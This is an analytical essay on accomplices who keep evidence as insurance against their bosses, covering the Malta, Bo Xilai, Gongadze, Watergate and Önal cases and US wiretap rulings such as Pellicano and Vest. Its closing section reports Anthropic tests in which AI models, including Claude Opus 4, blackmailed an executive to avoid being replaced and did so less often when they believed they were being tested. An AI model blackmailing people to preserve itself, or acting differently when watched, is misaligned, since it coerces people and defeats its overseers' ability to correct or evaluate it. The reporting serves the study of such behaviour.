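Theuma's survival is weak evidence that the recordings protected him. They could not have deterred Fenech before he learned of them in October 2018, and Theuma survived those months too. Fenech may have left him alone for the next 13 months because he never intended to harm him, which would be unsurprising if Fenech had nothing to do with the murder. Even if the prosecution was right about Fenech, he had other reasons to leave Theuma alive. The police were watching Theuma, so a second murder would have been very risky, and the prisoners might have talked if Theuma's payments to them had stopped.

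The simple model of deterrence suggests that Theuma was in the most danger in the last few weeks, when a guilty boss would have expected an arrest and a confession, and sparing Theuma would no longer have done much to keep him quiet. The file might still have deterred the boss if he believed that copies would survive Theuma. There is no sign that any copies would have survived him, although the police and several acquaintances knew that the recordings existed.

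The recordings had mixed results at best as leverage against Fenech. Theuma mainly feared taking the blame alone. In his taped conversations with Cremona, he repeatedly threatened to expose Fenech, and Cremona tried to talk him out of it. Theuma received reassurance and offers of money, but not the bail he wanted for the prisoners. Fenech might have made those offers without the recordings, since Theuma could have testified against him anyway. The threats may also have made Theuma look more likely to go to the police, which could have put him in greater danger.

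The strongest evidence that the recordings helped Theuma is the leniency he received. He got an agreement within five days of his arrest, while Muscat, who had gone to the police 19 months earlier with less to offer, went to prison. The recordings were not the only reason, because Theuma was also the one witness who said he had taken the order directly from Fenech. But they gave investigators something to check his story against before the pardon took effect.

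The recordings also had political consequences, as Fenech's arrest set off mass protests that ended with the prime minister's resignation. They were not enough to convict Fenech, but Theuma's pardon depended on his telling the truth, not on a conviction. The acquittal means that the jury was not sure of Fenech's guilt, and it is not a finding that Theuma lied.

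## Other aides, fixers and money handlers who kept evidence on their bosses

Theuma explained his recordings under oath. Reports that other aides and fixers kept evidence on their bosses usually have weaker support, such as a remark to a friend or a television speech. Several of these people died before anyone could question them properly.

### Neil Heywood's papers in Britain

Neil Heywood, a British businessman, ran errands and arranged overseas deals for the family of Bo Xilai, the Communist Party chief of the Chinese city of Chongqing. He died in a hotel there in November 2011. Coonan (2012) reported in *Dead Briton 'kept secret file on purged party boss'* that shortly before his death Heywood told a friend he had left papers on Bo's finances with a lawyer in Britain as an "insurance policy". The friend is anonymous, and five months later it was still unclear whether anyone had found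 the papers. They do not seem to have become public since.

A court convicted Bo's wife, Gu Kailai, of poisoning Heywood with cyanide, but accounts of her motive differ. Two sources close to the Chinese police told Reuters that Gu had asked Heywood to move a large sum abroad and was outraged when he wanted a bigger cut (Arab News, 2012). They said he answered that he could stay out of the deal and take nothing, but could also expose it. Prosecutors said at her trial that she believed he had threatened her son's safety in a quarrel over money (China Daily, 2012). Someone who attended the trial told the Los Angeles Times that Heywood had been demanding roughly $14 million for his share of a failed property development (*In China, Gu Kailai confesses in murder trial, court says*, 2012).

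None of these accounts mentions Heywood telling Gu about the lawyer. If Reuters' sources are right, he told her that he might expose her, but not that killing him would expose her too. In the model of the boss's choice, that raises *a*, the chance of exposure if he lives, but not *d*, the chance of exposure if he dies. He was also asking for money.

Some people dispute the official account. Channel 4's *Neil Heywood Had Demanded Millions of Pounds* cites an unnamed friend of the Bo family who claims that Bo's enemies framed Gu, and that she had laughed off an earlier demand from Heywood for tens of millions of pounds. The Chongqing authorities cremated Heywood's body without an autopsy, and Gu's lawyers questioned how the police had stored the blood sample that showed cyanide. Heywood may also have shared what he knew with MI6, the British intelligence service. VOA's *Murdered Briton in China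 Political Scandal Was MI6 Informant* (2012) reports that the Wall Street Journal found he had been giving the agency information on the family for more than a year.

### The police chief who recorded the boss's wife

The evidence that convicted Gu came largely from Wang Lijun, Bo's own police chief. He secretly recorded her telling him in detail how she had killed Heywood. He then helped to cover up the murder so as not to antagonise her, according to the official Chinese version (Los Angeles Times, *Chinese state media implicate fallen politician in murder scandal*, 2012). China Daily (2012) reports that he gave the case to a close friend of hers without telling the friend about the recording. Prosecutors said Gu had also conferred with Wang before the murder, a lawyer who attended her trial told The Christian Science Monitor (*A Chinese police chief faces secret trial*), which would mean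 that the evidence Wang kept incriminated him too.

Relations between Wang and Gu soured, and early in 2012 Wang told Bo that she was a suspect. He is not reported to have mentioned the recording. He soon lost his police post, and investigators began targeting his staff. Like Heywood, Wang had shown that he was a threat but not that his evidence would survive him. He had also done so before he had anywhere safe to go. That February he fled to the US consulate in Chengdu and asked for asylum. He left about a day later with central government officials.

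Wang gave those officials the documents he had collected. China Daily's *Details of the trials of Wang Lijun* (2012) adds that he wrote to Li Yang, a senior detective, asking him to turn in key evidence that included blood from Heywood's heart. Heywood's body had been cremated, so the blood was one of the few ways left to prove poisoning. If Li was keeping the evidence for Wang, he was a poor choice, because he later stood trial for his part in the cover-up.

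Gu received a suspended death sentence. Bo lost his party posts, and a court jailed him for life in 2013 for corruption and abuse of power. Wang got 15 years for offences that included the cover-up and his flight to the consulate. Bo controlled the local police, and Wang's file brought him down only after it reached people who outranked him and were willing to act on it.

### The bodyguard and the president's sofa

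Mykola Melnychenko, who guarded President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine, said he had hidden a digital recorder under the sofa in Kuchma's office. Oleksandr Moroz, the leader of the Socialist Party, told the public about the recordings in November 2000, two months after the journalist Georgiy Gongadze disappeared. In one recording, a man alleged to be Kuchma asks for Gongadze to be threatened, and another alleged to be the interior minister offers men he calls "real eagles", according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Gongadze v. Ukraine* (2005).

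Nothing in the judgment suggests that Melnychenko ever warned Kuchma or asked him for anything. He seems to have kept the recordings secret until he exposed the president, so they were never insurance in the sense of a threat held in reserve. He protected himself by leaving the country, and the United States gave him asylum in 2001.

Living abroad made his evidence harder to use. Ukrainian prosecutors asked him for the recordings and the equipment, and he refused, promising written answers instead. Gongadze's widow told the court that he had good reason to fear prosecution. Ukrainian experts had been unable to say whether the recordings were authentic, although an American laboratory had said they were. In September 2005 a former head of Ukraine's security service told journalists that further tests had so far found no tampering and had identified the speakers. The International Federation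 of Journalists' preliminary report, *The Gongadze Inquiry*, treats the official refusal to assess the recordings as a separate failure of the investigation.

Prosecutors opened a criminal case against Kuchma in March 2011. He denied involvement in the murder and called the recordings "illegal" and "falsified", the Kyiv Post reports. The law firm CMS's *Ukraine* explains that in October the Constitutional Court set limits on evidence gathered by people other than official investigators. In December a Kyiv court dismissed the case because Melnychenko had obtained the recordings illegally, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine Drops Murder Case Against Ex-President Kuchma* (2011). The court found that prosecutors had effectively no other grounds for bringing it, the human rights group KHPG notes. Less than two weeks later, the same court ruled that prosecutors had lawfully opened a case against Melnychenko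 in 2001, KHPG (2011) reports.

Kuchma served out his term, which ended in January 2005. No court has convicted him, but a parliamentary committee concluded that year that he had helped to organise the kidnapping and murder, which he denies.

### A letter to be opened after death

The Gongadze case also produced a file that came out because its holder died. Prosecutors accused Ihor Honcharov, a former undercover policeman, of leading a gang of ex-officers. After his arrest in May 2003, he was due to give evidence about the murder. RFE/RL (2003) reports that he had given the Institute for Mass Information, a Ukrainian journalists' group, a 17-page handwritten letter to open if he died.

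Honcharov died in custody on 1 August and was cremated two days later. By 5 August the institute had published excerpts from the letter on its website. In the letter, he named an official and predicted that this official would have him murdered and pass the death off as suicide or illness. The institute blacked out some of the names he gave because no court had convicted those people. It gave a copy of the letter to prosecutors, who confirmed in September that the handwriting was his.

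Prosecutors did not say they were investigating Honcharov's death as a suspected murder until nearly a year after publication, when *Leak forces Ukraine to investigate death of witness to murder* (Krushelnycky, 2004) described a secret official autopsy. The autopsy showed that someone had beaten him severely and injected him with thiopental, an anaesthetic.

Honcharov wrote in the letter that he had hidden audio recordings and a confession, and would reveal them to investigators in front of independent witnesses. That condition gave officials a reason to keep him alive if they wanted the recordings, but it left the people holding his letter without his best evidence. The authorities repeatedly said that his letters contained nothing useful to the investigation, a claim that Taran (2004) addressed on the institute's behalf in *The comment on the official request of the IMI*. The claim would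 have been harder to defend if Honcharov had given the journalists copies of the recordings or told them where to find them.

It isn't known whether the people guarding him had heard of the letter, and a secret one could not have deterred them.

### Hunt's demands and Dean's bank box

Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer, helped plan the June 1972 burglary of the Democratic Party's Watergate offices for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign. Nixon's men paid him and the burglars to keep quiet. In March 1973, a week before his sentencing, Hunt demanded about $120,000 more and warned that he might otherwise talk about the "seamy things" he had done for John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest aides.

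Nixon's taping system recorded the discussion that followed. On 21 March his counsel, John Dean, told him the blackmail would continue and might cost a million dollars over the next two years. Nixon replied that they could get the money. That night a campaign official had $75,000 delivered to Hunt's lawyer. Dean's estimate is a real example of M, the total a boss expects to pay, and Nixon was at first prepared to pay it. But the payment gained them only a little time, and it became part of the case against the people who arranged it.

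Hunt was threatening to testify, not to release a file. He had written evidence in two notebooks, but he had left them in his safe at the White House complex. Dean took charge of the safe's contents a few days after the burglary and later shredded the notebooks. The acting director of the FBI burned other papers from the safe.

Dean took more care with his own evidence. As he came to suspect that his colleagues would make him the scapegoat, he removed classified papers from the White House, including a 1970 plan for illegal spying on American dissidents, and put them in a bank safe-deposit box. Nixon dismissed him on 30 April 1973. Within days Dean gave the keys to John Sirica, the judge in the burglary case, saying he feared someone would otherwise destroy the papers. He was seeking immunity from prosecution and wanted a court to have the papers, and he did not set up a dead man's switch.

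The papers embarrassed Nixon but did not prove that he had taken part in the cover-up. Dean's evidence for that was mainly his memory, and when he testified to the Senate in June it was his word against the president's. Nixon's own tapes, discovered a few weeks later, settled the matter by supporting Dean on the main points. Few accomplices can count on their boss having made such recordings. Nixon resigned in August 1974. Hunt spent 33 months in prison, and Dean pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and served four months.

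### Cemil Önal and his employer's tapes

Cemil Önal managed money for Halil Falyalı, a casino owner in northern Cyprus whom the United States wanted for money laundering and drug smuggling. Gunmen killed Falyalı in February 2022. Turkey suspected Önal of involvement, which he denied, and Dutch police arrested him at Turkey's request in 2023. Turkish Minute reports that Dutch courts refused to extradite him and that he left detention in March 2025.

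He then gave journalists more than 20 hours of interviews. In The Namibian's *Inside the Global Online Betting Empire of a Slain Turkish Cypriot Businessman*, he describes passing about $15 million a month from Falyalı's organisation, mostly to ruling-party officials in Turkey and northern Cyprus. He also told the Dutch authorities that his knowledge of bribes put his life in danger, according to Hetq's *Murdered Man Told Dutch Authorities He Feared Attack*. Prosecutors had been in regular contact with him about threats but thought they had too few concrete leads to open an investigation.

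On 1 May 2025 a gunman shot him dead at a hotel in Rijswijk, near The Hague. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Turkish Cypriot journalist threatened, source murdered after reporting on alleged government corruption* (2025) reports that Ayşemden Akın, a Turkish Cypriot editor who had published his allegations, received a threatening call the day before the shooting. The killers had scouted the area several times, according to Drimble's *Verdachten Rijswijkse terrasmoord verkenden plek uren voor de aanslag* (2026), which covers the first hearing against a 31-year-old suspect in August 2026.

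It is still unclear who ordered Önal's killing. A Turkish journalist quoted in Dutch News' *Man shot dead at Rijswijk hotel is Turkish murder suspect* (2025) said that someone had silenced him. That could be true even though Önal had already talked, since he might have said more or testified. But Falyalı's friends might also have wanted revenge on the man they thought had killed Falyalı. There is no report that Önal had threatened anyone with a file, or that his death led to the release of one.

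Falyalı may have had a file of his own. The Turkish mafia boss Sedat Peker said that Falyalı held sex tapes of politicians and officials who had stayed at his hotels, and a journalist reported an accusation that he had used them to bargain his way out of prison, according to Turkish Minute. Charges against Falyalı were dropped in December 2021, and he died about two months later. Önal claimed that the Turkish state then sent a man to recover the tapes, who reportedly kept five for himself. Cyprus Mail's *Journalist who received death threats and police at loggerheads over protection* (2025) reports that Turkey's government called the allegations unfounded. Unlike Theuma's recordings, which were useful only to him and the police, the tapes, if they existed, were valuable to anyone who got hold of them, so Falyalı's enemies might have hoped to take them as well as to suppress them.

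### Jack Warner's broadcast

Jack Warner, a politician from Trinidad and Tobago, was once a vice-president of FIFA, football's world governing body. In June 2015, a week after American prosecutors announced corruption charges against him, he said in a paid television broadcast that he feared for his life. He had compiled papers, including cheques, about FIFA's dealings and his country's 2010 election, and had placed them in "different and respected hands". He then told a rally that even his death would not stop what was coming.

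Warner came to no physical harm, and the many documents he had promised never appeared. He spent the following years fighting extradition to the United States. FIFA's president, Sepp Blatter, had announced the day before the broadcast that he would step down, so Warner's threat cannot have caused that decision. The file may have been real and protected Warner, but it is at least as likely that nobody was planning to kill him. Threatening to release the papers was no use against American prosecutors, his most pressing problem, because they would have wanted to see them.

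### A witness with nothing left to hold back

Marius van der Merwe, a former South African police officer who ran a security company, testified to a public commission of inquiry in late 2025 under the name Witness D. He said that a suspect had died in 2022 after police and private guards tortured him, and that a senior municipal police officer had ordered van der Merwe to dispose of the body. He said he had obeyed out of fear and later reported it to investigators. The officer denied the allegation.

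On 5 December 2025 gunmen ambushed and killed van der Merwe outside his home, in front of his wife and children. The justice minister said van der Merwe had turned down an offer of protection. Police arrested a former special-forces policeman for the murder in March 2026.

Killing an accomplice who has already testified in public is unlikely to reduce the boss's chance of exposure, but a boss may still do it for revenge or to frighten other witnesses. No file can deter that, because there is nothing left to release. Van der Merwe's killers may also have wanted to stop him from testifying at a criminal trial, which he could still have done after speaking to a commission. Lodging sworn statements and recordings with prosecutors would weaken that motive, though not the desire for revenge.

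### The cases side by side

| Holder | Declared or secret | Independent keeper | Automatic release | Harm to the holder | Material released | Boss's fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heywood | File apparently secret, threat reportedly made | British lawyer, by one account | No sign of it | Murdered | No sign of it | Bo jailed for life, not because of the papers |
| Wang | Recording apparently secret, suspicions declared | Perhaps a detective | No | Lost his post, 15 years in prison | Yes, by Wang | Bo jailed for life |
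| Melnychenko | Secret until published | None known before publication | No | Exile and prosecution | Yes, through a politician | Kuchma finished his term, case dismissed |
| Honcharov | Unknown | Journalists' group and others | On death, but by people | Died in custody after a beating | Letter yes, recordings apparently not | Kuchma finished his term |
| Hunt | Threat to talk declared | None, notebooks in White House safe | No | Prison | Notebooks shredded | Nixon resigned |
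| Dean | Secret at first | Bank, then a judge | No | Dismissed, prison | Yes, by Dean | Nixon resigned |
| Theuma (Malta) | Declared | None known | No sign of it | None by his boss | Yes, after his arrest | Fenech acquitted |
| Önal | Claims public | Journalists had interviews | No sign of it | Murdered | Yes, while he was alive | Falyalı already dead |
| Warner | Declared on television | Several, by his account | Hinted at | No physical harm | No | Blatter already leaving |
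| Van der Merwe | Already public | Commission of inquiry | Not applicable | Murdered | Yes, as testimony | Accused officer denies it |

Three of the ten holders in the table were murdered, and a fourth died in police custody. But the table includes only cases that became news, so it can't show how often these files fail among everyone who kept one.

Such a list can be misleading. Suppose that 1,000 accomplices tell their bosses about a file, and that 950 of the files work. Outsiders hear of only 1 per cent of the successes, because everyone involved stays silent, but 80 per cent of the failures, because a murder attracts reporters. They would know of about 10 successes and 40 failures, and think that files work one time in five. If only 500 of the files worked, outsiders would hear of 5 successes and 400 failures, and put the rate at about 1 per cent. A handful of cases is too few to distinguish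 between these two situations. Even if 95 per cent of files worked, seven reported cases would include no successes more than a fifth of the time.

The real reporting rates are unknown, and other things distort the list too. Some files become public because their holders want leniency, as Theuma and Dean did, so living holders with opened files are easy to find. Investigators find others in searches, as the FBI did with the recordings of the Hollywood private detective Anthony Pellicano. Others, such as Warner and, before him, WikiLeaks, announce their files publicly, whether or not the files contain much. The famous cases also all involve famous bosses, so a driver who quietly used a file to protect himself from a small-time smuggler for twenty years would not appear on any list.

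Even a complete list of file holders would not show whether the files protected them, because most bosses never kill anyone and a holder who survives may not have needed the file. Comparing holders with accomplices who had no file has the same problem as comparing SafeBox members with other journalists, because people who feel threatened are more likely to make a file. Holders could therefore be killed more often than other accomplices even if every file made its holder safer.

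### Observations that survive the selection problem

No case in the table includes a confirmed automatic release. The only release that clearly followed a death, Honcharov's, depended on journalists who decided what to print and what to black out. They acted within four days, faster than most of the automatic services would have. Honcharov's case suggests that a file can survive its holder's imprisonment and death without any technology, as long as someone outside has a copy.

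None of the deaths is a fair test of deterrence, which would require a boss to kill an accomplice despite knowing that an independent keeper held damaging evidence and would release it. Gu apparently did not know about Heywood's lawyer, nobody has shown that Honcharov's jailers knew about his letter, and Önal and van der Merwe had already spoken in public. Falyalı's case comes closest, since people had talked openly about his tapes, but there is no evidence that he had arranged for anyone to publish them. Neither these deaths nor Warner's survival settles whether a declared file with a reliable keeper protects its holder.

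The most damaging evidence usually came from living holders who had decided to talk. Wang, Dean and Theuma gave theirs to the authorities when their positions had become desperate, and Melnychenko gave his to an opposition politician. Because they were alive, they could explain what they had. Wang and Dean still went to prison, and Melnychenko faced prosecution for making his recordings.

The boss's fate depended heavily on who received the evidence. Bo fell because the leadership in Beijing was prepared to remove him, and Nixon because judges and Congress could force him to hand over his tapes. But Kuchma still had power over the people investigating the Gongadze murder. On 22 October 2003 police arrested a general suspected of involvement. A week later Kuchma dismissed the prosecutor general, and on 6 November a court released the general, who disappeared. An accomplice who wants a file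 to frighten his boss must therefore give it to someone the boss can't dismiss or command.

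## Court rulings on recordings that accomplices make for themselves

The Kyiv court excluded Melnychenko's recordings of Kuchma. American federal law would probably have excluded them too, because he was recording other people's conversations. It is much looser about people who record their own conversations, as Wang Lijun did with Gu Kailai. It would also allow the driver's recordings, provided he had an acceptable reason for making them.

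### The federal rule

Recording other people's conversations is a federal crime unless a court has approved it or one of the speakers has consented, and the penalty can be five years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. A speaker can give that consent himself, so an accomplice may record his boss without telling her. He loses this permission under section 2511(2)(d) of Title 18 of the US Code if he records her "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act" (a tort is a wrong that the victim can sue over). In that case, section 2515 bars courts from hearing the recording or any evidence derived from it.

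The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches restrains only the government, but section 2515 of the federal Wiretap Act also excludes from evidence recordings that private people made illegally. The section covers only phone calls and speech, so it does not apply to text messages that an accomplice receives from the boss and keeps.

An early draft of the 1968 law let people record their own conversations for any reason, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2016). Congress added the condition about purpose after two senators proposed it to stop people from recording in order to blackmail, threaten or publicly embarrass the other speaker. Later courts used a phrase from the same debate to describe the opposite case, a person who records out of "a legitimate desire to protect himself".

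To exclude a recording, a defendant must prove that its maker more likely than not intended to use it to commit a crime or tort. Judge Kozinski (1999) applied this test in *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc.* to a television network whose employee had taken a job as a telephone psychic and secretly filmed her colleagues. The filming may have invaded their privacy, but the network intended to use it for a news programme, which was not a crime or tort. Kozinski added that a good purpose does not protect a recording that its maker also intended for a bad one.

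### Pellicano and his clients

The leading rulings on accomplices concern Anthony Pellicano, a private investigator in Los Angeles. Judge Clifton's 2015 opinion in *United States v. Christensen* describes how Pellicano bribed a police officer to search confidential databases, paid a telephone technician for the details he needed to tap lines, and had a programmer write software to record the calls. Pellicano was his clients' accomplice, but he also secretly recorded his own conversations with them, so his computers held proof of who had ordered the wiretaps.

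One client, the Hollywood director John McTiernan, paid Pellicano at least $50,000 in 2000 to tap the phones of two people, including the producer of a film he was directing. In a recorded call that August, Pellicano said he had more material than he could listen to, and McTiernan told him it would be useful to catch the producer bad-mouthing the studio's executives. The FBI already had the recording when an agent telephoned McTiernan in February 2006, and McTiernan told the agent that he had never discussed wiretapping with Pellicano.

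McTiernan pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received four months in prison. He then won the right to withdraw his plea because his first lawyer had not told him he could try to have the recording excluded. Prosecutors charged him again, with two lies to the FBI and one to the court. The judge refused to exclude the recording, and he pleaded guilty to all three counts while keeping his right to appeal. His new sentence was 12 months and a $100,000 fine, according to Judge Gilman (2012), in *United States v. McTiernan*.

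The other client was Terry Christensen, a lawyer who represented Kirk Kerkorian in a child-support dispute with Lisa Bonder. Christensen's firm paid Pellicano $186,000 around the time Pellicano was listening to Bonder's calls, including those with her own lawyers. Pellicano recorded more than 30 conversations with Christensen about the wiretap, and these were the main evidence at Christensen's trial. Christensen was sentenced to 36 months in prison. He argued that lawyer-client confidentiality protected the recordings, but the appeals court found that less than a tenth of the 370 pages of transcript might have contained anything confidential to Kerkorian.

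Both clients also argued that Pellicano had made the recordings to help him commit crimes. Their best evidence was the opening statement he gave while representing himself at his own trial. He said he recorded his calls to remind himself of what he had to do and what each client wanted, and encrypted the recordings so that nobody else could listen.

The trial judge, Dale Fischer, was willing to assume that Pellicano's recording of McTiernan was part of a to-do list of crimes. She still admitted it, because otherwise almost any recording a criminal made of his own crimes could count as criminal record-keeping. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed in 2012. Judge Gilman reasoned that Pellicano could have tapped the phones without keeping a reminder, so the recording was "not essential to the actual execution of an illegal wiretap". A blackmailer's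 recording is different because the blackmailer uses it to commit the crime.

Christensen lost on the same point in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Terry Christensen* (2015). He also argued that Pellicano needed the recordings to collect his fees, and that Pellicano was double-dealing and so breaching his duty to Christensen. The court answered that fees came up only in the first recording, so the first theory could not have excluded the rest. It rejected the second because evidence of a breach of duty is not a means of committing the breach.

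It is doubtful that Pellicano was keeping an insurance file. Gilman wrote that his recording "was not made to protect himself", though the court took the to-do list as given and had not held a hearing on his motives. In Christensen's case, Fischer had thought it more likely that Pellicano wanted an accurate record in case Christensen later distorted their conversations, or that he had no particular purpose. He also recorded many mundane calls. The recordings were admissible on either view, but only keeping an accurate record resembles what the driver is doing.

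Fischer also considered whether Pellicano had planned to blackmail Christensen. She found no evidence of it, and noted that Christensen had not explained how Pellicano could threaten him with the recordings without incriminating himself. The driver's voice on his own recordings weakens his leverage over his boss, but by the same reasoning it could help him in court, because his boss would find it harder to prove that he made them for blackmail.

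### Protection, receipts and blackmail

Gilman and the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2016), which answered Christensen's petition to the Supreme Court, describe a line of cases in which criminals recorded one another.

| Case | Why the person recorded | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ruppel (1982) | To improve his position in plea bargaining | Admitted |
| Vest (1986) | To have proof of a bribe and enforce the deal | Excluded |
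| Underhill (1987) | To keep a record of illegal bets | Unlawful purpose, but admitted |
| Dale (1993) | To prevent later accusations that he had led the conspiracy | Admitted |
| Cassiere (1993) | To stop anyone misrepresenting the conversation later | Admitted |
| Jiau (2013) | To make sure he understood insider-trading tips, because he was hard of hearing | Admitted |

The person who made the recordings in Dale had much the same worry as Theuma, who feared being blamed for the whole murder. Ruppel is also useful to the driver because it lets him record with a deal in mind from the start. A court is unlikely to treat a plan to take the recordings to prosecutors as a criminal purpose, since it is a plan to report a crime.

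The Vest case began when Jesse James Waters shot a police officer, Frank Tarantino. Waters agreed to pay Tarantino $300,000 to fix Waters's trial and keep him out of prison, and another officer, George Vest, was to carry the money. Waters secretly recorded Vest when he handed over the first payment, as proof in case Tarantino denied receiving it. Waters went to prison anyway. He then had acquaintances tell Vest that the tape would go to the federal authorities unless Tarantino kept his side of the bargain. Vest lied to a grand jury about the bribes and was tried for perjury. The judge excluded the tape from that trial because Waters had made it to force Tarantino to carry out the deal.

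Waters and the recorder in Cassiere both wanted proof of what someone had said, but one wanted it to rebut a false story later and the other wanted it to enforce a corrupt bargain. Someone who records a boss promising him money for a crime could have either aim, and may not know which mattered more to him.

If the corrupt partners in Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model rely on a recording as evidence of their deal, Vest suggests that a federal court should exclude it, which would weaken the threat to report. A signed note would still support the threat, because section 2515 covers only intercepted conversations.

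Despite Vest, a boss may fail to keep such a recording out of evidence. In Underhill, two men had recorded gambling calls in Tennessee, where keeping gambling records was a crime. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, found that their purpose was criminal but allowed the recordings as evidence against them and against a third conspirator who had not agreed to the taping. The law firm Morrison & Foerster called this an exception that Congress never wrote. Prosecutors in that circuit may be able to use a recording that a court in Massachusetts, where Vest stood trial, would exclude.

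Christensen's lawyers also attacked the Ninth Circuit's requirement that a recording be essential to the crime. They pointed out that the mail-fraud statute uses a similar phrase, "for the purpose of executing" a fraud, and that under Supreme Court precedent the mailing need only be a step in the plot. This is a reasonable objection to the test's wording. But the Department of Justice answered that none of the conflicting rulings he cited had excluded a recording in circumstances like his, and that Congress could hardly have meant to let conspirators suppress their own tapes. The Supreme Court did not take the case.

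### When a protective file becomes a threat

The Ninth Circuit still follows *McTiernan*. In *Planned Parenthood Federation of America, Inc. v. Newman* (2022), anti-abortion activists had posed as staff of a company that supplied fetal tissue to researchers, and secretly recorded Planned Parenthood employees. A jury found that they had broken the federal wiretap law 42 times. The appeals court reversed that part of the verdict because the improper purpose must be separate from the recording itself. The purpose must also exist when the person makes the recording.

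Whether a court admits the driver's recordings could depend heavily on when he decided to demand money. Suppose he records his boss in March because he is afraid of her, and in June, short of money, he demands $10,000 for his silence. The demand is probably a crime, but by the Newman reasoning it does not change why he made the recordings, so a court could still admit them. If he was already planning the demand in March, the court could exclude them.

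His boss would say that he had planned the demand all along, and the demand would be her best evidence. Fischer rejected Christensen's blackmail theory partly because more than five years had passed with no sign of a threat, and Christensen himself would have had evidence of one. A boss who has been threatened does have that evidence, perhaps in a text message. The driver takes less of this legal risk if he keeps the file secret, because telling his boss about it makes her a witness to how he used it.

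The federal blackmail statute, Section 873 of Title 18, makes it a crime to demand or receive money or any "other valuable thing" in return for not informing on a violation of federal law, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. Smuggling is a federal crime, so the statute would cover the driver's demand for 10,000 dollars. If he tells her only that the recordings will come out if she kills him, he seems to be outside the statute because he is not asking for anything valuable that belongs to her. It is less clear whether the statute covers using the recordings to keep the customs video private, though a prosecutor could argue that her silence is a valuable thing. State extortion laws may cover more.

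None of the cases in the table involves a file meant to deter a murder. The phrase about a legitimate desire to protect oneself would help the driver, but the court in Jiau listed threatening the recorded person among the improper uses, and he does mean to threaten her. The threat probably has to be a crime or a tort to count as improper, since the statute says so, and warning someone not to commit murder is neither. A careful driver would still not ask for money or favours in the warning.

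If a boss killed her accomplice, she would have trouble keeping his recordings out of evidence. She would have to show that he made them to blackmail her, which could give the jury a motive for the murder. If he were alive and the court excluded the recordings, he could still testify from memory, but the jury would have only his word.

The driver's friend might also be in legal danger. *18 U.S.C. § 2511* (2023) makes it a crime to disclose or use a recording while knowing that someone made it illegally. A friend who knew that the driver had made the recordings for blackmail could therefore break the law by sending them out. The press has more protection. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio host could broadcast an illegally recorded call about a public matter because he had played no part in recording it.

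Recent disputes over section 2511(2)(d) have moved away from criminals taping each other. In December 2025 the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce (2025) filed a brief in a case about applying the section's crime-or-tort exception to ordinary business practices. The Chamber argues that Congress aimed the exception at blackmail and espionage, and that the act of recording cannot itself be the crime or tort that makes the recording unlawful. A ruling against the second argument could matter to accomplices, because recording is itself illegal in some places.

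### Places with different rules

California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to the recording. Judge Fischer wrote that Pellicano had apparently violated California law by taping his clients, and that this might be one reason he refused to testify. But she admitted the recordings as evidence, because a federal court looks at what he intended to do with them. A driver in Los Angeles could therefore make a recording that convicts his boss in federal court but exposes the driver to a state charge or a lawsuit. The activists in Newman had to pay damages for breaking Maryland's wiretap law even though they won on the federal wiretap claim.

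Ukraine has been stricter about who may gather evidence. According to CMS, the limits its Constitutional Court set in 2011 applied to material that outsiders obtained through deliberate investigation. An accomplice who set out to collect evidence against his boss would have had trouble using it in court there, even if he recorded only his own conversations. In Malta, by contrast, Theuma's secret recordings helped him win a pardon and reached the jury.

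### When the police find the file first

The investigation that led to Pellicano's recordings began on the morning of 20 June 2002, when the reporter Anita Busch found that someone had punctured her car's windscreen and left a dead fish, a rose and a sign reading "STOP". An informant then recorded a man named Alex Proctor saying that Pellicano had hired him to vandalize the car. In November the FBI searched Pellicano's offices for evidence of this and took his computers and storage devices. Clifton recounts that as agents learned more about Pellicano's business, they got further warrants in July 2003 that let them seize the recordings of Christensen.

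Encryption had not kept the recordings private, and Pellicano and Christensen both lost their challenges to the warrants. The 2003 warrant allowed agents to take "all audio recordings of telephonic conversations". Christensen called this far too broad, but the Ninth Circuit held that limits stated elsewhere in the warrant made it specific enough.

The same could happen to the driver if police searched his flat over an unrelated theft. His switch would not go off, because he could still ring his friend on Sunday. The copy in his friend's drawer would be safe, but he could no longer promise his boss that the recordings would stay secret. He would also have less to offer prosecutors, who could play the recordings to a jury without his help. He might still get a deal if they needed him to explain what his boss meant, as investigators in Malta needed Theuma.

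The accomplice's boss would have less reason to kill him for the recordings, since his death would not get them back from the police. She might still want to stop him from testifying about them. He would be in the most danger if she learned of the search before the police offered him protection.

The recordings also incriminated Pellicano. In August 2008 a jury convicted him alongside Christensen of conspiracy and illegal wiretapping, which brought his total to 78 counts over two trials. The judge sentenced him to 180 months in prison, five times as long as Christensen's sentence and 15 times as long as McTiernan's. In 2015 the appeals court threw out his convictions for computer crimes, upheld those for racketeering and wiretapping, and ordered a new sentencing.

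## Tests and incidents in which AI systems threatened or hired people

To take the place of the driver's boss, an AI system would have to use compromising information against people and get them to carry out its instructions. AI systems have done each of these things in tests, and a real service now lets them hire people. No AI system is publicly known to have held compromising information over people it had hired. This is only moderately reassuring, because successful blackmail would probably stay out of the news, as a working insurance file does.

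### An AI that threatened an executive

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 as an assistant with access to an invented company's email. Some messages implied that the company would soon replace the model, and others that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

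Anthropic's researchers published a larger study that June, covering 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario, the model managed email for an invented firm called Summit Bridge. It could learn from the messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but in some versions the researchers gave it a goal that clashed with the firm's new direction.

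Leading models resorted to blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, according to VentureBeat. Claude Opus 4 was at the top of that range. None of the models used blackmail in a control version with neither pressure.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. The runs were grouped by the model's own conclusions, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap. But the gap suggests that a test can understate how often a model would do this in a real situation.

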